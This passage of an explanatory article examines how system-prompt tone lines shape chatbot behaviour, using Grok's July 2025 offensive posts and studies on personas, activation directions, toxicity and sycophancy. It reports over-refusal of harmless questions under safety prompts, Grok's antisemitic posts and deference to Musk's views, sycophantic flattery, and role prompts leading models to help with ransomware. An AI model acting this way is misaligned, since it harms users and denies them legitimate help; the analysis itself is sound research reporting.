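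A prompt is therefore distinct from the persona it describes. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona's expression as the average score of the replies for that persona, given a particular prompt and question. With the same model weights, the score can be low under the default prompt and high under one that requests the persona. A company that tested only its default prompt would learn how often the persona appears under that prompt, but little about how easily another prompt could bring it out.

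#### Doubts about the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and every goal in its replies belongs to a simulated persona. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that people picture wearing a friendly mask, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They place a "router" view between these two, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona answers. Training a model to keep users engaged might then produce a mechanism that switches to whichever persona holds their attention, even if no single persona has that aim.

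Some observations don't fit the idea that the model is a pure simulator. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model completed the user's sentence with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1%. The version without post-training usually showed no such preference. The Assistant's traits had evidently spread to text written in the user's voice.

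Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks. They were under 1% of the total in one study, but they often concern refusals. A model's willingness to refuse may therefore depend less on inherited characters than its tone does. Inherited features may also be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the theory than it is.

### Directions inside the model

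The first detailed evidence that an instruction shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction came from prompts meant to make models safer. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined why a prompt that warns against harmful requests makes a model refuse more of them. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful questions, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might make it more likely to refuse.

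Researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight small open models, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. The models' activations for harmful and harmless questions were already distinct without a prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where refusals were common. One of Meta's models refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with Meta's own.

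The models are now old and were small even for their time, and the prompts concerned safety rather than tone. Still, the result is hard to explain if models follow instructions strictly literally, because a warning about harmful requests gives no reason to refuse a question about recycling. The models could have been trying to follow the warning and done it badly. Either way, a general instruction changed the answers to unrelated questions.

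#### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much wider range of characters. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked three open models the same 240 questions in each role. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the replies in which it actually played the role. They then looked for the directions that accounted for most of the variation between roles.

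In all three models, the main direction ran from fanciful characters, such as bards and tricksters, to professional ones, such as reviewers and analysts. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average activations across the roles. When they moved base models along this axis towards the Assistant, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people when completing sentences. So the axis seems to come largely from pretraining.

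The researchers repeated the mapping with 240 traits instead of roles. In Llama, the traits least similar to the default Assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant, while the most similar included patient, diplomatic and supportive. By this measure, someone who wants a chatbot to sound edgy is asking for a persona far from the one post-training produced. In the role mapping for Qwen, the third most important direction ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers, spies and saboteurs, and the researchers tentatively labelled it as running from empathetic to blunt. That label is their interpretation, and they did not test whether telling the model to be blunt moves it towards the saboteurs.

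Distance from the Assistant also affected behaviour that the role prompts did not mention. The researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in each role, then sent it a harmful request, for example about running a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the second request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. Although an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, the demon gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make bad behaviour possible, and the persona the model moves towards determines how likely it is.

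Finally, the researchers tried to prevent the harm by limiting how far the activations could move. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $v$ for the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ for the lowest permitted value, they applied

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The product $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how Assistant-like the activations are. The formula raises it to $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With this limit applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, harmful replies to prompts that cast the model in a harmful role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four standard tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen continued to play a broker who dealt in inside information but steered the user towards legal alternatives. The prompt was unchanged, so the shift in activations must have contributed to the harm.

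None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none used extended reasoning. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight line can represent everything about the Assistant.

#### Rudeness and malice as separate traits

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when such directions form. They looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, humor and impoliteness in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. Since a base model doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex who had either the trait or its opposite and let the model continue the text. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two versions of Alex.

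Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They changed considerably by the end of pretraining, but when the researchers added the early versions to the finished chatbot's activations, the corresponding traits still became stronger. The first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates sample conversations, suppressed only impoliteness. Evil and sycophancy weakened at the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse replies.

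A system prompt doesn't need to teach a chatbot to be rude, because the model develops that ability almost from the start of training and keeps it through the training that makes it polite. The results are also evidence that rudeness and malice are separate traits. They had distinct directions from the earliest usable snapshots, and post-training suppressed them at different stages. If an instruction to be blunt makes a model malicious, the instruction must be moving both directions, which can happen if the two traits often occur together in the training text. Only testing can show whether a given line does this in a given model.

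### Why lines combine

xAI blamed three lines for Grok's posts: one gave it permission to offend, one told it to reflect the tone of the thread, and one told it to be engaging. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to think about such combinations. They treat text in the prompt as Bayesian evidence for a persona, and a push along an internal direction as a change in the persona's prior. Both then add up on the scale of log-odds, where the odds of a persona are its probability divided by the probability of everything else:

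$$\log \frac{P(p)}{1 - P(p)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ reflects the model's initial inclination, $m$ is the strength of the push, and $N$ is the number of example exchanges in the prompt. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to each case. The exponent lets later examples add less than earlier ones.

They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes or no to questions about itself. The personas included psychopathic, narcissistic and nihilistic ones. The formula's predictions for cases outside the fitting data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. With few examples, the model kept its usual answers. As the number of examples grew, it switched to the persona's answers over a fairly narrow range. A push along the internal direction predictably made the switch happen after fewer or more examples.

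The abrupt switch comes from converting log-odds back into probabilities. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises a probability of 0.1% to about 1%, which few people would notice, but raises 10% to more than 50%. An extra line can therefore have little visible effect in one prompt and a large effect in another that already contains similar evidence.

To see this in the Marlow example, suppose that a thread full of insults multiplies the provocateur's odds by ten and leaves the ratio between the other two personas unchanged. The rate of offensive replies is then as follows.

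| | Calm thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line about bluntness | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| With the line | 2.0% | 10.1% |

The line adds about 1.8 percentage points in a calm thread and more than 8 in a hostile one. It shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both, but readers of the replies experience the change in percentage points. Testing the line only on calm threads would underestimate its effect on hostile ones by more than a factor of four.

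The factor of ten for the thread probably depends on the prompt. Posts by strangers are normally weak evidence about how the chatbot should speak, since a customer service account often replies civilly to people who insult each other online. An instruction to reflect the tone of the thread, like the one Grok received, makes those posts much stronger evidence. In a thread about gardening, the same instruction produces friendly replies.

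Permission to offend also matters only when the subject gives an occasion for offence. In the gardening thread there is nothing to permit, but in a thread about a hated group the permission removes one reason not to join in. An instruction to be engaging is harmless if a helpful fact is the most engaging reply, but it can lead the model to imitate insults if earlier posts show them attracting attention. These effects don't require persona inference. A model that simply obeyed all three lines would also write something lively, in the manner of the thread, without trying to avoid offence. In a hostile thread, such a reply would be close to what Grok posted.

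Some evidence suggests that the latest message in a conversation has an especially strong effect on the reply. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations with users and found that the content of the user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant persona. Practical questions kept the models close to it, while emotional confessions, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular voice in a piece of writing moved them away. The models had no system prompt, and each conversation was private, with a single simulated user, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an instruction to match the tone would add.

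Bigelow and colleagues have not tested tone instructions either. They used small models and repeated examples that each supported the same persona. A single sentence in a system prompt may have more effect than a single example because post-training gives the system prompt special importance. Two sentences may also overlap, so the second adds little. The additive formula is a reasonable first guess for how the lines combined in Grok, but only measurements on Grok could confirm it.

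### Observations that would separate the explanations

All three explanations can account for a chatbot becoming ruder after its operators tell it to be blunt, but they predict different results in less obvious tests.

| Test | Literal obedience | Persona inference | Internal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the line to one subject, such as code | Other subjects stay as they were | Some of the change spreads to other subjects | The change spreads wherever the activations still shift |
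| Describe a blunt speaker but give no instruction | Little change | Much the same side effects as the instruction | Side effects in proportion to the shift |
| Add an innocent reason for the bluntness | Equally blunt, with no change in side effects | Equally blunt, with fewer side effects | A smaller shift along hostile directions |
| Compare many replies to the same question | Every reply is somewhat blunter | Most replies are ordinary and a few sound like someone else | A similar shift in every reply |
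| Cancel the shift but leave the prompt alone | Side effects remain | Side effects vanish if the shift carries the persona | Side effects vanish |

In the test that gives an innocent reason, the operators might write, "Our users are professional editors who have asked for unsoftened criticism." The prompt still tells the chatbot to be blunt, but that instruction is now weaker evidence that the chatbot is meant to be a provocateur. Adding this reason to a prompt is similar to explicitly asking for insecure code during training.

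Comparing a description with an instruction requires prompts that contain only one of the two. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts alter a model's computation, uses some that come close. One describes the model as a grumpy old man who hates technology, without any instruction about how to answer. Another states that the model has no restrictions and may answer any question freely, but doesn't give it a character. If the model with the first prompt were also ruder about subjects other than technology, persona inference would be the natural explanation.

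The refusals of harmless questions are evidence that literal obedience is not the full explanation, and so are the effects of tone in users' own messages. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the politeness of test questions without changing their content or adding instructions about quality, and found that both accuracy and the length of the computation changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 3% better with a neutral tone than with a rude one, whereas a rude prompt was close to the best choice for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. These opposite results also make it risky to assume that a finding about tone in one model applies to another.

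Persona inference is harder to tell apart from a plain shift along a direction, and the spread of replies may be the most useful evidence. Grok's posts as "MechaHitler" look like a different character rather than a slightly blunter version of the usual one, which fits persona inference. However, people share the most shocking posts, so screenshots would look like that even if every reply had become somewhat worse. A random sample of Grok's replies from July 8 would settle the question. Outsiders can run the other text-based tests on any chatbot whose system prompt they can set, but cancelling a shift requires access to the model's activations, which only the company has for most commercial chatbots.

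## How large are the measured effects?

In September 2025, the New York Times published an outside test of how xAI's instructions had affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters used Grok's API to ask the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. WUSF (2025) reports that the Times examined thousands of answers, so the reporters must have asked each question many times.

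### Political slant in Grok's answers

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of May 16, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of July 6, which contained the line about politically incorrect claims, it said that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. In June, Grok had told users the opposite, in the answer that annoyed Musk and that NPR considered accurate. On this question, the edit made Grok less accurate and less neutral.

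By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The statistics and graphics site FlowingData reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and the company reversed this within days. On July 8, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by July 11, with new instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff".

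The answers moved in both directions, which shows how little control a general instruction gives. xAI chose the wording, but the model determined how it applied to each question, since neither "politically incorrect" nor a warning about media bias specifies a position on taxes or abortion. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not intend for a third of the answers to move left.

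Changing a single answer seems to be much easier. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to fix this by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. If xAI did this by putting the desired answer in the prompt, the method is precise but works only for questions someone has anticipated.

The tally alone is also weaker evidence of a general shift than it sounds. "More than half" of 41 could mean that as few as 21 answers moved right, while about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move in either direction, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time. The pattern by subject is more informative, since random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

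xAI also offers businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, and about as ChatGPT and Gemini did, The Decoder reports. If that version has the same weights as the public one, most of the slant must have come from the prompt. The weights still mattered, because they determined which answers the instructions moved left and which they moved right.

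The comparison between dates is reliable only if the reporters used the same model throughout, and xAI launched Grok 4 in the middle of the period. Each prompt also differed from the last in several lines, so the results can't be attributed to any single line. The Times measured political slant, not offensiveness. Its survey questions, sent through the API, were not part of a hostile thread, and if the reporters took their prompts from xAI's public file, they left out the retired instructions that xAI blamed for the July 8 posts.

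*Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's published prompt for a more controlled comparison. The experimenters rewrote it to favour a conservative Christian worldview while keeping its structure and tone. Their method for detecting ideological bias, which they had developed on short, invented prompts, appeared to work on the long one too. A slant can therefore remain detectable among the many other instructions in a commercial prompt, although this was a single, deliberate rewrite and did not concern tone.

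### How well people predict a prompt's effects

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, compared what people expected their system prompts to do with measurements from inside a model. Eighty people in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, they predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between two opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest.

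The measurements came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model made by Meta. For each scale, the researchers had a second model write five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama produced 400 replies, and a third model rated how strongly each one expressed the trait. After discarding replies that didn't match their prompts, the researchers found a direction $b$ for each scale from the difference between average activations, as in the work on the Assistant Axis. The score of a participant's prompt was then

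$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ stands for the model's activations at the last token of the system prompt. The score measures how far $a$ extends along $b$. With only two numbers instead of thousands, $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (0, 2)$ would give a score of $8/2 = 4$. Finally, the researchers divided each score by the most extreme one they could obtain from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible.

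Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. The researchers excluded a sixteenth trait, toxicity, because none of the participants' prompts activated it.

These scores describe one small model's activations after it had read the system prompt and before any user had written to it, not its replies. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores for equivalent content, so the scores don't depend on meaning alone. The scores tracked the intended strength of a set of test prompts well for toxicity and empathy, but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

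"Misjudged" is also a strong word for what the participants did, because they had a fair idea of which prompts would score higher. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, at 0.68 for empathy. They got the level wrong, but someone who rates a chatbot 7 out of 10 for empathy is not estimating a percentage of the most extreme score in the researchers' tests. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the coarse ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

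About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before they started chatting. They did not revise their prompts more often than the other group, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but their trust had not grown significantly more during the session. If the chart raises trust without improving predictions, it would be a doubtful safeguard.

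### Offensive language

The clearest measurements of offensiveness come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*. They instructed three models to behave like someone with a high or low score on one of six traits from HEXACO, a framework psychologists use to describe personality. The models then continued 1,199 openings from the especially provocative "challenge" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences. Perspective, an automatic classifier, estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table gives the average probability, multiplied by 100.

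| Personality in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low extraversion | 10.1 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Low emotionality | 15.1 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |

Asking for a disagreeable personality made all three models 10 to 20 points more toxic. In one example, GPT-4o mini continued a sentence about people who criticise the speaker. With no personality requested, it offered them a "comeback trophy", but when asked for low agreeableness, it called each of them an "absolute fool".

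Most of the other personalities lowered toxicity, even ones with no obvious connection to kindness, such as low extraversion. The measured effect of low agreeableness therefore depends on the baseline. For GPT-4o mini, it added 19.8 points compared with no personality and 22.9 compared with low extraversion. Low emotionality made almost no difference to Llama or Qwen.

Wang and colleagues found that prompting for low honesty-humility made the models flatter people excessively. The classifier rated the flattery as harmless, so low honesty-humility looks like an improvement in the table. A company that scored only toxicity could choose such a prompt and get a sycophantic chatbot.

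The researchers also gave the models 3,014 openings from BOLD, which was not designed to provoke toxic text. Low agreeableness raised the average score from 2.6 to 4.5 for GPT-4o mini, from 3.1 to 15.3 for Llama and from 3.5 to 10.1 for Qwen. In the Marlow example, a line about bluntness added more offensive replies in a hostile thread than in a calm one. GPT-4o mini and Qwen fit that pattern because their scores rose more on the provocative openings, but Llama's rose slightly more on BOLD. Testing only ordinary openings would have suggested that GPT-4o mini was almost unaffected and Llama was affected most, but GPT-4o mini's score rose most on the provocative ones.

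Finally, the models answered 29,246 multiple-choice questions about pairs of people from different social groups. The questions never contained enough information, so the right answer was always "unknown". If $c$ is the share of right answers and $t$ is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype, the bias score is

$$S = (1 - c)(2t - 1)$$

A model that answers "unknown" 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in three quarters of the other cases scores 5%. Low agreeableness raised the score from 1.6% to 3.4% for GPT-4o mini, from 1.5% to 6.4% for Llama and from about zero to 1.9% for Qwen. These increases are small, but disagreeableness as a trait has nothing to do with race, religion or disability.

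All these figures come from prompts that describe a personality, not from instructions such as "be blunt". In HEXACO, disagreeable people are impatient, critical and slow to forgive, so the prompts asked for ill temper. A request for directness might have a much smaller effect. An average of 33 doesn't mean that a third of the replies were offensive, because many mild scores can produce the same average as a few extreme ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) addresses this by also measuring how often the score reaches 0.5.

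#### Grok's public replies

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial measure of how often Grok used offensive language in practice. The researchers collected 182,707 public conversations on X from March to early October 2025 and ran another automatic classifier on Grok's replies. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity, general toxicity or insults. It flagged no identity attacks, even though the period includes July 8.

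That zero can't be right for everything Grok posted. xAI had said it was deleting the worst replies, and researchers can collect only what remains. In July the researchers also sampled only about 150 conversations per six hours, or about 400 for the 16 hours when the retired instructions were live. A classifier trained to detect abusive wording may also miss an insinuation such as "every damn time". Migliarini and colleagues describe their rate as a conservative lower bound, but they count some replies that insulted nobody, including a condolence message translated, at a user's request, with swear words and in the style of Snoop Dogg.

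Three annotators read the flagged replies and found two common triggers: users asking Grok to play a character, and users writing aggressively, which Grok then copied. Deshpande and colleagues had already described the first in a 2023 study of ChatGPT with assigned personas. The second resembles the effect xAI attributed to its instruction to reflect the tone of a post. But Grok called a user "dipshit" in March, months before the code change, so either it could copy hostility without that instruction or the instruction was already in its prompt. The dataset can't show which is true, because xAI changed Grok's prompts and weights several times during these months.

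The low rate also helps explain why experimenters use provocative openings. They would need about 26,000 ordinary replies per prompt version to detect a doubling from 0.09% at the usual statistical thresholds.

### Descriptions of social groups

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models describe groups of people more negatively depending on whether the system prompt or the user's own message names the user's group. In each condition, six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 200 words about each of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists and people with chronic illnesses. A classifier scored how negative the descriptions were.

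Let $s_{i,j}$ be the negativity of the description of group $j$ for a user from group $i$. The bias for group $j$ is the difference between the audience that received the most negative description and the one that received the least negative:

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

The researchers averaged this over all the groups and compared the two conditions. Naming the audience in the system prompt raised the average by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the user's message identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who take ideas from both sides. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, it described centrists as people who often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up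 for the nation.

Position probably does not explain all of this, because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message did not. If that instruction caused part of the effect, the result is more relevant to tone, because a vague instruction about manner led the models to disparage groups it didn't mention. The measure depends only on the two most extreme of 50 audiences, so one odd description can change it considerably.

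Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. Naming the audience in either place changed the rankings by broadly similar amounts, although for five of the six models, naming it in the system prompt moved the rankings somewhat further from those given with no audience named. The models' language was generally not abusive in the way Grok's had been. The researchers measured negative sentiment because they thought leading models now control outright toxicity well enough that measuring it reveals few differences.

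### Accuracy, sycophancy and refusals

An instruction about tone can also make a chatbot less reliable, and friendliness seems riskier than coldness. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on warmer versions of ordinary replies. They then asked them factual and medical questions and tested whether they would support conspiracy theories. Errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example that London is the capital of France.

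Those figures come from post-training, but the researchers also tried the same warmth instructions as system prompts on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Errors rose again, most when the user stated a false belief (by up to 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen), but the prompts generally had smaller and less consistent effects than the training. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites the study as published in *Nature* in 2026 under a more cautious title, in which warmth "can reduce accuracy".

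In the experiment closest to an instruction to be direct, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the opposite of warmth by training two of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the test. This suggests that directness need not make a model less accurate, though the researchers did not try this style as a system prompt, and their training replies were neutral rather than rude. Warmth training barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests, whereas one of the safety prompts described earlier made a model refuse far more harmless questions.

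*FIGS* (2026) tested a system prompt that told models to prioritise accuracy. All eight models wrongly agreed with users less often, by clearly more than the measurement uncertainty. But they also failed more often to acknowledge users who deserved some validation, and about half of the new failures were severe. Other wordings had the same side effect in some models. On a smaller set of 200 scenarios, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy caused it in three of four models, and even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth caused it in two.

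*FIGS* also measured how much the results vary when the same prompt is tested again. The rate of sycophancy changed by 3 to 5 points and the rate of failed validation by 4 to 11. The effects of the prompts were much larger, but a test of this size could easily miss a change as small as the 3% drop that later led Anthropic to withdraw a length limit from Claude Code.

#### The tone of users' messages

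Experiments on the user's own tone have mostly found small effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude versions of exam questions in six subjects. Tone made a noticeable difference in a few areas for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, but no significant difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over all subjects, the effect largely disappeared for every model.

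In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on 50 questions, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 80.4% with neutral wording to 82.6% with very rude wording, the worst and best of five tones. The difference is about one question. Ordinary rude wording scored barely higher than neutral. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, the best tone differed between models, and rude wording gave GPT-4o its highest accuracy and shortest answers.

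These differences are too small and inconsistent to justify choosing a tone for the sake of accuracy. The results don't show that tone lines in a system prompt are harmless, because the experimenters changed the user's tone instead of the system prompt, and they scored multiple-choice answers, which doesn't measure whether the model insults the user.

### How far the results apply to current models

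*FIGS* is the only controlled experiment above that tested models current in autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. It shows that a few sentences in a system prompt still change how such models treat users, though it did not measure insults or hatred. Wang and colleagues measured offensive language, and Neumann and colleagues measured disparaging descriptions, but both used models from 2024.

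Newer models may be as sensitive to system prompt wording as older ones, or more so. Developers have trained them to avoid toxic language, which should lower the baseline rate, but also to follow instructions better, which could increase the effect of a line about tone. In tests by Neumann and colleagues, each company's larger model responded more strongly to the system prompt than its smaller one.

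The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to another model than its size. Low agreeableness increased toxicity in all three models, on both sets of openings, but the increase ranged from 2 to 20 points. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* reduced sycophancy in all eight models, which came from seven companies.

Many recent models also reason at length before they reply, unlike most older ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares the toxicity of reasoning models with that of conventional ones under three system prompts. The first tells the model to continue the text, the second orders it to be toxic, and the third forbids toxicity even if the user asks for it. An instruction to be blunt falls somewhere between the first two. Testing it as a fourth prompt would show how far a single sentence about tone can move toxicity from the level under the first prompt toward the level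 under the second.

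## Can a model be made direct without being made offensive?

Companies tell their chatbots to be direct because hedging, moralising and flattery also harm users. The cautious reply to the restaurant question offends nobody, but a user who gets it may still put their savings into a failing business. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, warns in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that sycophancy can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health or finances. When Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it praised her material so lavishly that she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that such replies can cause distress, and said it would revise its training and system prompts to steer the model away from them.

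Anthropic also tries to limit needless caution. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated November 9, tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and not to refuse requests that are "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable".

Two studies give some reason to think a model can be direct without insulting anyone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that rudeness and malice had separate internal directions in the open model they examined, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models in a direct, neutral style with little or no loss of accuracy. But neither team measured how often a model insults people when it is instructed through its system prompt to be direct.

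A careful instruction may be more likely to make a model cold than abusive. In an example from *FIGS*, a user's peers have just humiliated them for saying the earth is flat, and the user still insists that it is. A physics lecture that ignores the humiliation contains no insult or error, but the benchmark counts it as a failure called the "paternalism trap".

Making a chatbot less sycophantic doesn't necessarily change how it refuses harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that intervening inside models to lower sycophancy did not consistently improve their refusals, and that raising sycophancy also changed refusals little. A company that reduces its chatbot's sycophancy therefore has to test refusals separately.

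### What xAI wanted from Grok

Musk promised an "edgy" truth-teller when he launched Grok in 2023, according to Citizen Digital's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. The Decoder reports that he later wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts". One can reasonably argue that permission to make unwelcome claims would make a chatbot more accurate, because a chatbot that has learned to avoid giving offence may blur or withhold true statements that some people resent.

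Mahadevan objects that such an instruction simply yields more politically incorrect output. The Decoder sees the instructions as an attempt to build Musk's own politics into the model, and points out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion before answering. xAI acknowledged this behavior and, as Willison (2025) reports, added a line on July 15 requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

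The argument that a chatbot should state unwelcome truths also doesn't support the wording xAI chose. A claim is "politically incorrect" because of who would object to it, and it can be true or false. An instruction to state what the evidence supports, whoever objects, would cover the true claims and exclude the false ones. It would also cover facts that annoy the right, such as those in Grok's June answer about right-wing violence.

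### How companies have reworded their instructions

In April 2025, OpenAI changed a ChatGPT system prompt while it was withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. According to Willison, the earlier text told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The replacement told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Outsiders, not OpenAI, published both texts, but OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin confirmed that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since released a fix.

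OpenAI later said that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the flattery, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap until the company had restored the earlier model. Any improvement could have come from the new wording or the restored model, so the two prompts show what OpenAI wanted but not how well the new one worked.

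After the July 2025 incident, xAI revised Grok's system prompt and removed its open permission to offend people. The new prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". A list of Jewish surnames is anecdotal, so this condition gave Grok a reason to reject the "empirical observation" it had made on July 8.

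Other changes dealt with Grok's sources and with users who tried to provoke it. xAI extended its warning about biased media to cover X users, which matters because Grok seems to have drawn on troll accounts. For controversial questions that needed a search, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties. xAI also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format. These instructions are well suited to the failures of July 8, but xAI has not published a test of whether they reduced offensive replies.

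OpenAI now lets users choose how direct ChatGPT should be. Its help page describes a "Candid" personality that combines blunt honesty with encouragement, an "Efficient" one that answers without extra words, and a "Cynical" one that is sarcastic but "not hostile". Since December 2025, users have also been able to ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

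The help page includes sample replies to a user who asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago. The Candid reply is "Probably, yeah", followed by reassurance that this is human. The Efficient reply points out that the user is "assuming intent from silence" and can't conclude anything from an hour's delay. The Cynical reply teases the user about inventing plot twists. All three challenge the user's assumption without treating the user as stupid. OpenAI presumably selected these examples, so they don't show how the settings perform on a hostile subject.

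OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* offers several sample prompts for businesses that write their own. The most direct one requires feedback that is "clear and corrective without sugarcoating" and criticism delivered "with kindness and support". OpenAI demonstrates this prompt with a question about the number of federal holidays in 2026, which gives the model nothing to criticise.

These wordings differ in several ways that could affect how much offence they cause.

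| Wording | Character or action | Target | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, retired line: "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Character | People | None |
| Grok, revised line: "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | Action | Claims | Empirical evidence |
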